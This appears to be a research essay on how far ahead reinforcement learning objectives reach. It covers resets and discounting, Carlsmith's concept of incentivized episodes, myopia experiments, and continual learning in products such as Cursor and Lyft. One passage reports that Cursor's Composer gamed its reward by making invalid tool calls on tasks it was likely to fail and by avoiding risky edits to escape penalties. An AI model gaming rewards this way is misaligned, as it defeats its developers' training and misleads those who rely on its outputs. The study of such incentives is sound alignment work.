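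Wan and colleagues then varied the penalty, leaving it out of the reported reward rates. Raising it from 1 to 100 reduced SAC's resets on Humanoid from 215 to 2.2, while its reward rate hardly changed, from 7.64 to 7.61. The same increase raised TD3's reward rate on Humanoid from 6.21 to 7.78 and PPO's on Ant from 2.34 to 4.08, but lowered DDPG's on Ant from 7.13 to 4.60. The penalty therefore affects both the objective and how well an algorithm learns.

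In the last five tasks, falls did not trigger resets, and the agent chose the probability of a reset at every step. Many agents did about as well as with predefined resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse. DDPG earned a reward of 4.1 per step there, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earn with predefined resets. It reset about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps.

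Giving later rewards more weight often made learning worse. On Humanoid with predefined resets, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the margin over random actions by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Swimmer was an exception, with large gains for TD3 and SAC. Adding 100 to every reward also severely hurt performance in almost every case.

Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward, removed the harm caused by adding a constant to the rewards. It also reduced SAC's loss on Humanoid at a discount factor of 0.999 from 68% to 9%, but on the modified Ant without resets the loss stayed at about 41%. Its average benefit across the 15 robot tasks ranged from 8.5% for PPO to 158% for SAC. Most of SAC's average benefit came from Swimmer, and the average over the other 14 tasks was about 7%.

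### Why agents get stuck

Farrahi and Mahmood trained SAC without time-based resets but kept the resets after falls. Their version treats a fall as an ordinary step from the state before it to the standing position after the reset, and subtracts a running average from the rewards. On Hopper, the robot often earned a higher average reward than with episodic SAC by repeatedly diving forward, falling and starting again. Its total reward between resets was below 1,000, which is about what it would get for standing still through an episode. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward for staying upright and added a penalty of 500 for a fall, the robot hopped as well as one trained in episodes.

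They then investigated why learning fails without time-based resets, using a robot arm that earned a reward of 100 each time it reached a target. The target moved only after a success, so a reset affected only the arm. With a reset every 50 steps, the arm learned the task. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned far more slowly, and the arm often stayed at its joint limit for long periods. Their tests suggested that the critic was the cause. When its estimates differ greatly between states, the policy keeps choosing whatever has the highest value and stops exploring.

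Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. One was layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic network, and the other was making the policy more random whenever the average reward stopped rising. On a real robot arm, with one run per method, the only method that worked was added randomness without layer normalization. Layer normalization alone led to emergency stops. In simulation, agents learned Hopper and Walker2d without time-based resets or either remedy, so the difficulty of learning without resets depends on the task.

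Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found a problem with long stretches of experience that does not come from exploration. They trained SAC with resets between 1,000 and 200,000 steps apart. On a running task, performance fell sharply as the resets became less frequent, although their spacing should make no difference because the task stays the same however far the robot runs. They attribute this to bootstrapping, since each estimate depends on the next in a chain that can be 100,000 steps long.

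Treating future value as zero at every thousandth step, although nothing ended there, effectively solved the problem on the running task. For a learner that does not know the step number, this resembles a 0.1% chance of termination at each step, so a discount factor of 0.99 behaves roughly like 0.989. A small error in the objective can therefore be worth accepting if it makes the estimates more stable. The change did not help a simulated fish learning to swim to targets, because the fish also had to undo each success before it could practise again.

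Sharma and colleagues also tested methods that learn to return the robot to a starting position, with an outside reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On a peg-insertion task, the best of these methods succeeded 2% of the time, while an agent with frequent resets succeeded 100% of the time. On a task of moving a mug around a table, the methods scored 94% to 98%, and the agent with frequent resets scored 80%. The methods can also be more robust to changes in where the robot starts. From random starting positions on the mug task, the scores of two of them fell by 2% and 14%, while the score of the agent with frequent resets fell by 37%.

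Learned recovery does not help if the environment cannot be restored. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) had a simulated arm push objects near the edge of a table. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the margin at the edge shrank, while with resets it stayed at zero. When there was a shelf within reach to catch the objects, the share was zero with or without resets. Part of the gap comes from exposure alone, since a 0.1% risk per step compounds to about 63% over 1,000 steps.

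### What the word "episode" reveals

Four learners could all train on the machine with $p = 0.001$ in episodes of about 100 steps and still disagree about how much it is worth to start with the machine running:

| Treatment of the cut | Advantage of a running machine |
|---|---|
| Zero at the cut, time left known, no discounting | 90.7 at the start, 9.9 with 10 steps left |
| Bootstrapping at the cut, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 83.5 |
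| Bootstrapping at the cut, average reward | 500 |
| Random reset treated as an ordinary step, average reward | 83.5 |

The length of an episode limits the horizon only if the learner assigns zero value to everything after the episode ends. Otherwise the horizon depends on the discount factor, on how resets enter the updates and on how fast consequences fade. Carlsmith's definition of an episode, which may differ from the developers', allows for this gap between episode length and horizon. Training without episodes doesn't guarantee a long horizon either, since a continuing task can still have a low discount factor.

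Episode length limits how much unbroken experience the learner gets, and therefore what it can find out. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, note that a reset can refill resources, undo the agent's changes to its surroundings and rescue it from bad states. If the learner treats such a reset as an ordinary step, its estimates will reflect a world in which used-up resources come back by themselves. Once the resets stop, those estimates will understate how much future reward is lost by using the resources up.

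## Which consequences reach the learner when training never ends

Developers decide where an episode ends, but the learning algorithm determines which outcomes change the policy. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the two. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action in which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences.

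Intuitive episodes often match the span over which training rewards consequences, because developers tend to reset the environment between episodes and actions in one have no obvious way of affecting the next. But this match is not guaranteed. Even if each prediction of a single word by a language model is called an episode, training can still reward the model for preparing further ahead, because the computation behind one word also feeds into the predictions of later words.

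### A ceiling that rises with time

Carlsmith reasons that if training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can last at most six months. Something the model does in January may have an effect in August, but the updates have stopped by then, so the effect cannot change the model. For an action taken on June 1, the limit is one month.

When training has no end date, the longest delay after which an action's consequences can affect an update grows by a day every day, but it is always finite. On day 400, an action from day 1 has had 399 days to produce consequences that could affect an update, and yesterday's action has had one. An average-reward objective gives a reward ten years from now the same weight as one today, but no update made so far can have responded to that future reward.

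With some algorithms, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than this upper limit. If a system trained for ten years with an algorithm that credits each action only with the reward of the following minute, its incentivized episode would still last a minute.

The ceiling is also measured in different units from a discount factor. Carlsmith notes in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* that he defines the episode in calendar time, while a model may track simulated steps or words exchanged with a user. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is about 100 steps, which is less than two minutes for a program that acts once a second and more than three months for an assistant whose user replies once a day.

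### A gift to the next day

Carlsmith illustrates the difference between the two episodes with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each day an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If one agent acts on all the days, this is a continuing task with two states, which record what the agent did yesterday:

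| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Took yesterday | 1 | 0 |
| Gave yesterday | 11 | 10 |

An agent that always gives averages a reward of 10 a day, and one that always takes averages 1. If an agent that normally gives takes once, it earns 11 instead of 10 that day and 0 instead of 10 the next, and then its rewards return to 10 a day. The lapse lowers its total reward by 9, which is the difference in differential value between giving and taking.

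A discounted learner should give whenever $10\gamma > 1$, which holds for any discount factor above 0.1. A learner that treats midnight as a termination should always take, because taking earns 1 more that day. The environment is the same in all these cases, and the objective determines whether the next day's loss counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* has a mirror image of this task, in which pressing a button adds 1 to this episode's reward and subtracts 10 from the next one's, so pressing it also lowers total reward by 9.

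It is less obvious what a learning algorithm with a one-day horizon will do, because an agent that often gives will often start the day with an extra 10, which might reinforce giving. Carlsmith's understanding, after discussions with reinforcement learning researchers, is that ordinary policy gradients learn to take. But he remained unsure about an agent that cannot tell whether it received a gift and whose updates grow with how far the reward exceeds expectations.

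For REINFORCE, a short calculation settles the matter. Let $p$ be the probability of giving and let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of giving. An update after giving raises the parameter in proportion to $(1-p)\,r$, and an update after taking lowers it in proportion to $p\,r$, where $r$ is the day's reward. The average change is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big(r_{\text{give}} - r_{\text{take}}\big) = -p(1-p).$$

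Yesterday's gift adds 10 to today's reward whether the agent gives or takes, so it cancels out of the average change in the parameter. At $p = 0.9$, on a day after a gift, giving raises the parameter by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ and taking lowers it by $11 \times 0.9 = 9.9$. Since the agent gives nine times out of ten, the average change is $0.9 - 0.99 = -0.09$. The average is also $-0.09$ on a day after a take. Subtracting an expected reward from $r$ does not change this average, as long as the expectation does not depend on today's choice. If the algorithm instead credits each choice with that day's reward plus the next day's, the average change becomes $+0.81$, and the agent learns to give.

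The individual changes are much larger than their average, so an agent may drift towards giving for a while by luck.

### Experiments with short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar task with smaller payoffs. Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. If a cooperator defects once, its total reward falls by 1/2. The agent does not observe its previous action.

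The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which should make the agent defect, and counted a run as a failure if the agent cooperated more often than it defected. They wanted defection because they were looking for ways to stop a system from influencing its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. An agent trained to maximize only the current step's reward has no incentive to make its users more predictable.

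REINFORCE almost always passed. Its policy had one parameter, which started at a random value, and the agents learned to defect, as the calculation above predicts.

Q-learning sometimes failed to learn to defect. At a discount factor of 0, its estimate for each action is the average reward that action has earned so far. The agents chose the action with the higher estimate, except for random exploration at a rate of 10%. In 10 of 30 runs of 3,000 steps, they kept cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, they learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

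This happens because the agent tends to repeat its actions. Most cooperative steps follow another cooperative step and earn 0, whereas repeated defection earns −1/2. Occasional exploratory defections earn +1/2 and raise the estimate for defecting. If that estimate overtakes the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 from the second time on, and the estimate for defecting falls again. The averages therefore attribute to each action some of the reward that the previous action caused.

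To produce the effect, Krueger and colleagues started each agent with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and made the first step follow a cooperative one. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to think exceptions are common.

*Population-based training* failed more readily. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, and the procedure ranked them by their reward on the last step of each interval between replacements. In tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, agents often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals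 were short.

One reason is that selection acts over a longer period than the individual learners do. A learner that cooperated on the second-to-last step of an interval earns more on the last step, so it is more likely to survive. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection procedure with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

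But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, because a learner's current policy indicates what it probably did before. Suppose five agents cooperate and earn 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the procedure copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 but the original earns −1/2, because it also defected on the previous step. One step later both earn −1/2, and copies of the three remaining cooperators begin to replace them.

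Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level without selection, although populations of 10 with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work in a simulated news service, where showing a topic increased users' interest in it and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. The simulation is crude, and its designers built in the influence on users, so it shows only that selection can strengthen such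 influence where it exists.

Training that never ends allows many rounds of selection. If developers compare versions of a system every three months and keep the one with the best results, effects that take weeks to appear can influence which version they keep, even if each update counts only the next minute of rewards. Carlsmith mentions a similar process, in which researchers try different learning algorithms and keep those that work best. He thinks this kind of selection generally exerts much weaker pressure than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the network's parameters.

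### Consequences that a critic predicts

Carlsmith's definition counts a consequence only if it actually happens and an update then responds to it. In a footnote, he considers a human supervisor, very good at forecasting, who predicts how many gold coins a model's action will eventually bring and updates the model before any coins arrive. With perfect forecasts, the updates would be the same as if the supervisor had waited. He still excludes forecasts from the definition, but notes that they could produce models that optimize over long periods even when the incentivized episode is short.

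This exclusion leaves out the usual way actor-critic methods learn about the distant future. A bootstrapping critic automatically predicts later reward from the next state, and the method updates the policy using that prediction before the reward arrives.

On the three-state loop, a learner that trains on two-step pieces from random states, and bootstraps at the end of each piece, still learns to leave A. It does so even though any piece that includes leaving A ends before the reward of 6. If only observed consequences count, the incentivized episode is at most two steps long, but training also discourages the agent from ignoring the third step. Carlsmith roughly describes the incentivized episode as the span that training punishes a model for not optimizing. That span is at least three steps here, while his causal test allows only two.

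Training can create pressure to account for a consequence even when that consequence is absent. The gift task shows the opposite mismatch, in which an actual consequence influences an update without creating that pressure. Under REINFORCE with a one-day horizon, yesterday's gift changes the size of today's update but does not, on average, push the policy towards giving.

Every temporal-difference update corrects a critic's forecasts against an observed reward, so the forecasts have to agree with experience, at least locally. On the loop, the policy learns about leaving A from what happened after other visits to B and C. A human supervisor who rewards decisions that seem good for a company's long-term profit gets no such correction unless someone later compares the supervisor's forecasts with the accounts.

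A critic can even look further ahead than training has lasted by combining many short stretches of experience. Consider the machine that switches between running and stopped with probability 0.0001 per step. Suppose 1,000 copies run in parallel for 100 steps each, half starting in each state. They produce 100,000 transitions and, on average, ten switches. A tabular average-reward learner that fits these data exactly would estimate the advantage of running over stopped as 50,000 divided by the number of switches. Ten switches give 5,000, which is the true advantage. About 90% of that advantage accrues in the first 11,500 steps. At one step per second, the critic's estimate would cover more than three hours after less than two minutes of training.

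The data constrain such an estimate only loosely. With seven switches instead of ten, the estimated advantage would be about 7,100, and with thirteen, about 3,800. The estimate also assumes that the machine will behave in its third hour as it did in its first two minutes. If every machine wears out after an hour, nothing in the data could reveal it, and the critic's estimate would be wrong.

The critic must also be able to observe whatever links an action to its later rewards. Suppose an average-reward learner plays the gift task, updates from one day's reward at a time and has no record of yesterday's choice. Every morning looks the same to it, so the critic gives them all the same value. These values cancel in the temporal-difference error, and taking looks better than giving by 1. If the learner can see yesterday's choice, the critic learns that a morning after a gift is worth 10 more,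 and giving looks better by 9. Both learners have the same unlimited objective. The learner without the record could still learn to give if it counted two days of actual reward before bootstrapping.

### An objection to the definition

A reader's comment under Carlsmith's text argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. The commenter says the end of training is the only point after which consequences cannot, by definition, influence the model. The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode" because the definition identifies the events that produce the updates but leaves open what those updates encourage.

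In the main example, a developer deliberately rewards concern for the distant future. The developer could reward behaviour that usually indicates such concern or, with good enough tools for inspecting a network, the internal patterns that constitute it. All the rewards would arrive early, but training would clearly favour long-term goals. The commenter also rejects the distinction between direct and indirect pressure, since anyone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they adjust. On this view, the important factor is how reliably good performance within the episode goes together with a goal that extends beyond it.

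The commenter objects to a statement in Carlsmith's discussion of where goals beyond the episode come from. Carlsmith writes that, by definition, training does not directly pressure a model to have such goals, and that it punishes them when they lead the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. The commenter calls the first claim false as a general statement, but accepts that the objection may have little practical effect if it only changes "impossible" to "rare".

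Nobody had replied under the post by September 2025. Carlsmith anticipates part of the objection in his own text. He grants that a long-term goal may sometimes earn more reward within the episode than a short-term one, for instance because it is simpler or because supervisors reward decisions that appear to serve long-term profit. He accepts that it is natural to describe such cases as direct pressure towards the long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because it extends past the outcomes that the updates respond to, though he says a precise definition might be tricky.

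The commenter is right that the definition cannot establish what training encourages. A bootstrapping critic is a better example of this than the inspection, because it is already common and doesn't require a developer who wants long-term goals. It also weakens Carlsmith's second claim. With a switching probability of 0.001, repairing the stopped machine subtracts 200 from the reward and lowers the total over the next 100 steps. An average-reward critic with accurate estimates would still reinforce the repair, even if no training run had lasted longer than 100 steps. Carlsmith's second claim holds for algorithms that use only the rewards observed within the episode.

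None of this determines the trained system's goals. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, short-sighted training may produce short-sighted thinking but is not sufficient for it.

### Three horizons

The phrase "how far ahead training looks" can refer to the horizon of the stated objective, the horizon of the learned estimate, or the longest delay after which an action's actual consequences have influenced an update. They can differ by large factors, and none of them is always the longest:

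| Case | Stated objective | Learned estimate | Observed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state loop in two-step pieces, $\gamma = 0.99$ | About 100 steps | About 100 steps | 2 steps |
| 1,000 machines for 100 steps each, average reward | No limit | About 11,500 steps | 100 steps |
| Gift task without a record of yesterday, one-day updates, average reward | No limit | The same day | The next day |
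| One machine for a million steps, average reward, fast-moving estimate of the reward rate | No limit | About 100 steps | More than 10,000 steps |

The machines in the table switch with probability 0.0001 per step. In the last case, the estimated reward rate moves 1% of the way towards each new reward, which is too fast to preserve the machine's long-run advantage.

Another year of training would increase the longest delay at which a consequence could be observed by a year. It would not change how far ahead a discount factor makes the agent look. The learner in the gift task would still take every day, because the mornings are identical and recording more of them would not show what the agent did the day before.

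## Whether learning during deployment leads to objectives without an end

When learning stops and whether the objective ends are separate choices. A coding assistant could update its policy every hour for ten years while each update counts only the reward for one suggestion. A stockroom controller could learn to maximize average reward in a simulator and never change again after installation. All four combinations exist:

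| | Objective ends | Objective has no end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stops | AlphaGo, which learned from whole games of Go and stayed fixed when it beat Lee Sedol | The ATRPO robots, which learned from average reward and stayed fixed during evaluation |
| Learning continues | Cursor Tab, which learns from individual code suggestions | Lyft's ride matching, which keeps updating its estimates of drivers' future earnings |

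In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the usual practice *train-then-fix*, in which developers train a policy, hold it fixed in use, and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. The three researchers argue that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reward after release and its environment is too complex for it to find an optimal policy. Like Pan and colleagues, they allow the tasks to be episodic or continuing.

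In one experiment, friction builds up in the joint of a simulated pendulum. A fixed policy eventually fails, while a policy that keeps learning maintains its performance. The policy would have to change because the joint has changed, whether the objective counted reward over ten seconds or over an unlimited time.

Meinert and colleagues make the same separation in their list of desirable properties for continual learners. They want an agent that gets no labels marking the boundaries between tasks, operates in a single run without resets, and learns throughout. They note that none of these properties implies the other two.

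### Cursor Tab

The AI code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next update, so each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

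In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The full objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\; a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\big],$$

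where $s$ is the state of the programmer's code and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

The average reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe raising is an average over separate requests. The distribution of situations $P$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the updates leave out any effect a suggestion has on later situations. A policy gradient for the long-run average reward would have nearly the same form, but with the differential value of the action in place of $R(s,a)$ and the distribution of situations that the policy itself produces in place of $P$.

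Suppose each rejected suggestion irritates the programmer and reduces reward over the rest of the day by 0.5. If later rewards counted, the model should show a suggestion only when $0.75p - 0.75(1-p)$ is positive, which requires a chance of acceptance above 50%. The single-step objective would leave the threshold at 25%. But Cursor could also raise the threshold to 50% by increasing the immediate penalty for a rejection from 0.25 to 0.75. A short-horizon objective can account for a delayed effect if the developers know its size and include it in the immediate reward.

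Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it accounts for the length of the suggestion and whether the model could move to other places in the code and suggest more edits there. The reward may therefore cover a short chain of suggestions, a detail that Behdin and colleagues omit when they call it single-step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

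### Lyft's driver values

Lyft's ride-matching system combines learning during deployment with a longer horizon. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes the system, which the company rolled out in 2021. Every few seconds, it pairs waiting riders with available drivers. Always sending the closest driver would ignore where the trip leaves that driver, so the system learns a value $V(s)$, an estimate of what a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours.

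After a trip from $s$ to $s'$ that pays $r$ and lasts for a time $d$, the system makes a temporal-difference update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

A waiting driver produces the same kind of update every four seconds, with a reward of zero. The system also uses the quantity in brackets as the score for choosing among possible trips, apart from an adjustment for cancellations.

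Azagirre and colleagues give $225 as an example value for a driver in Oakland at 7 am. Suppose two trips of equal length are available, with $\gamma^d = 0.9$ for both. A trip to San Francisco pays $45 and ends where a driver's value is $220, so its score is $45 + 198 - 225 = 18$. A trip to a distant suburb pays $50 but ends where the value is $120, so its score is $50 + 108 - 225 = -67$. Although the suburban trip pays more now, its negative score means the driver would be better off waiting.

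Updates don't have to wait until the driver's day is over, because the estimated value of being in San Francisco already reflects trips that other drivers made from there. The published update covers only trips and waiting, so logging off does not count as a termination. The sum of rewards has no end point, although discounting limits its practical horizon to hours.

Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off across its markets for weeks. Splitting users into two groups would have biased the comparison because both groups would have shared the same drivers. With the system on, requests that Lyft could not match with a driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimates that the system adds more than $30 million in revenue a year.

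Most market measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, which suggests that the effects of matching on them fade within hours. If so, removing the discount would not extend the critic's horizon very far. But a test that alternates within a week cannot reveal slower effects, such as drivers gradually leaving the company.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor later applied online training to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release updated weights about every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor still does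 most of the training in simulated coding environments and uses live training mainly because people are harder to simulate than computers.

In a comparison of versions, edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Finding out whether an edit persists can take longer than finding out whether the user complains. If Cursor chooses between versions on such measures, it can favour effects that arrive too late to be included in any single update, as in the experiments with population-based training.

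Composer also learned to exploit gaps in what the reward covered. Cursor at first discarded interactions in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls in tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems. Invalid calls let the model avoid penalties, much as a robot can escape later penalties by triggering a termination, even though no objective here extends much beyond the user's next response.

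Cursor attributes the progress of a later version, Composer 2.5, to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. The model builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-source model from Moonshot.

### What frontier laboratories update

Reports from the first half of 2026 describe no comparable practice at the frontier laboratories. Early that year, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that developers freeze a frontier model's weights on release, so praising an answer in a chat does not change them. In June, Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) criticized the laboratories for not training on what their models experience in use. Patel estimated that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. Laboratories may have changed their practice since, or may train this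 way internally without announcing it. By these accounts, the released models received no reward during deployment, and any horizon they had came from earlier training.

Many products appear to learn from their users. A chatbot that remembers someone's job has usually stored a text note in a separate database, which it consults later. In a Markov decision process, such notes are part of the state, so writing one leaves the policy the same and adds no new objective. Whether a model writes notes that will be useful next month depends on its earlier training. Good notes could raise the reward if one training episode covered several sessions, but writing them earned no reward if every episode ended before the model could use them.

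Periodic retraining changes the weights, and developers can choose a new objective each time. Behdin and colleagues see periodic retraining as an attempt to treat one continual problem as a series of separate ones, but they accept that it can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when and how to retrain.

Weight updates during use need not involve reward either. Google's Titans design, as described in Transformer, adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. When something surprising happens, the memory network changes its weights to bring its predictions closer to what occurred. A system could learn this way for years without any reward, so there would be no reward horizon to measure.

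In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the research organization Epoch AI used an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, to test learning through notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the final fifth of their games would count. None improved, and all scored far below an expert human, who achieved about 20 of the 21 objectives.

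Newer models have done better. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares runs of ten games, in which only the last two count, with runs of two. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. Part of GPT-6 Astra's sharp rise in score came from exploiting a single powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned from its standard test. An outside audit found that models could plausibly learn in this test only through notes and automatic summaries of earlier play, and that the setup probably understated what models can do.

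The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, and the objective ended with the tenth game. The models still used the first eight games to improve a later score, because they knew from the instructions which games would count.

Forecasts of when AI systems will keep learning during deployment differ widely. Ten AI safety researchers took part in a 2026 survey, though not all answered every question. Five of seven thought it less than 50% likely that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of the seven put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners, and three of the six put it above 70%. "Transformative" meant able to do, without supervision, the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.

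On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Two comments objected that the survey's definition of continual learning seemed to require weight updates and would exclude a model that writes down new skills for itself. With so few respondents, the forecasts mostly show disagreement. They also cover only whether systems will keep learning, not how far ahead the rewards will reach.

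### Pressure towards longer objectives

Behdin and colleagues list four reasons why a deployed system's situation keeps changing. Its own actions alter the environment, outside conditions shift, people change what they want from it, and it meets things that were absent from training. The last three are reasons to keep learning but don't favour any particular horizon. The first is also a reason to count later rewards, because a system that alters its environment, such as a news recommender, will otherwise ignore the later effects of its actions.

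Longer jobs add to this pressure. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but will concern a finished result instead of a single edit. Patel considers jobs whose outcomes may take months or years to appear, such as building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign.

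A job that lasts for months is still an episode if it ends. The argument for an objective without an end is stronger when one job affects the next. Suppose a coding agent maintains a program and handles 50 requests a month. A shortcut saves one hour on the current request but adds six minutes to every later one. If each request is an episode, the agent should always take the shortcut. If the episode is a month and nothing counts afterwards, the agent should avoid shortcuts until the last ten requests and then take one every time, because fewer than ten later requests remain to be slowed down. A year-long episode would only delay the switch to the last ten requests of the year. For an agent trained on average reward, there would be no point at which shortcuts become worthwhile, provided its critic could recognize the accumulated shortcuts in the code.

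Deployed systems also cannot go back and try again. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the real world never resets to allow repeatable episodes, and an agent never returns to exactly the same situation. They would drop the distinction between training and testing, and treat all past experience as training and all future experience as a test.

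Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the *big world hypothesis* that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent therefore has to keep updating its approximations. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

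Sutton also helped introduce Differential Q-learning, so the average reward would be a natural objective for such agents. But the big world hypothesis does not require that objective, because an agent too small for its world has to keep revising its estimates even if it only predicts the next minute.

### Why rewards may stay short

Patel wants AI systems to learn on the job, but he also explains why current training favours episodes. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare the results. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications instead, but this takes a lot of labour. No one can rerun an election campaign thousands of times while varying one decision. Patel calls learning in changing environments without resets a known open problem, and current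 models need far too much data to learn from a few unrepeatable outcomes.

Detecting a habit's small effect on the success of long projects takes a lot of data. Suppose month-long projects succeed half the time, and one of the agent's habits raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. Developers would need about 20,000 projects with the habit and 20,000 without it to detect this difference at two standard errors. Cursor Tab receives more requests than that in ten seconds.

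Frequent updates make long delays harder to handle. Cursor wants to update each version of its model with data from that same version, because older data makes learning harder and raises the risk of over-optimizing the reward. If the company releases a version every five hours and a project's outcome arrives after 90 days, the outcome came from a version more than 400 updates old. Feedback that arrives within the hour suits this training much better.

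Developers can also keep episodes short and include forecasts in the reward, as the supervisor does in Carlsmith's footnote. In the maintenance example, when the agent finishes the request, a reviewer would reduce its reward by the harm they expect a shortcut to cause. Developers could instead keep months of experience in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, without updating the weights. Patel doubts that this can work indefinitely, because the stored context would keep growing with every user.

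A critic that bootstraps would avoid much of the waiting, and Lyft's system shows that this can work in a large business. But Lyft's states consist mainly of places, times and local supply and demand, which recur constantly. Lyft also chose a simple weighted sum instead of a deep network because it wanted a more transparent system for a critical service. The state of a half-finished legal case or a young company is much harder to describe and rarely recurs.

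On this evidence, learning during deployment will probably lengthen objectives well before it removes their end points. Coding tasks that take hours need longer episodes, but developers can lengthen episodes and still reward each task separately. Critics that carry value from one session to the next will more likely appear first in services such as ride matching and recommendation, where similar situations recur millions of times.

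### Continual learning without the average reward

Some advocates of continual learning also reject the average reward. Behdin and colleagues object to using it to evaluate agents because the long-run average is independent of the starting state only if the environment is at least weakly communicating. Real systems violate this condition when they fail irreversibly, shut down, or lose users for good.

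Bowling and Elelimy criticize the same kind of assumption. They argue that estimating an expected sum of rewards requires either repeated resets or a measure that does not depend on where the agent starts. The second option works only if the agent can reliably undo its earlier actions, which real environments do not guarantee.

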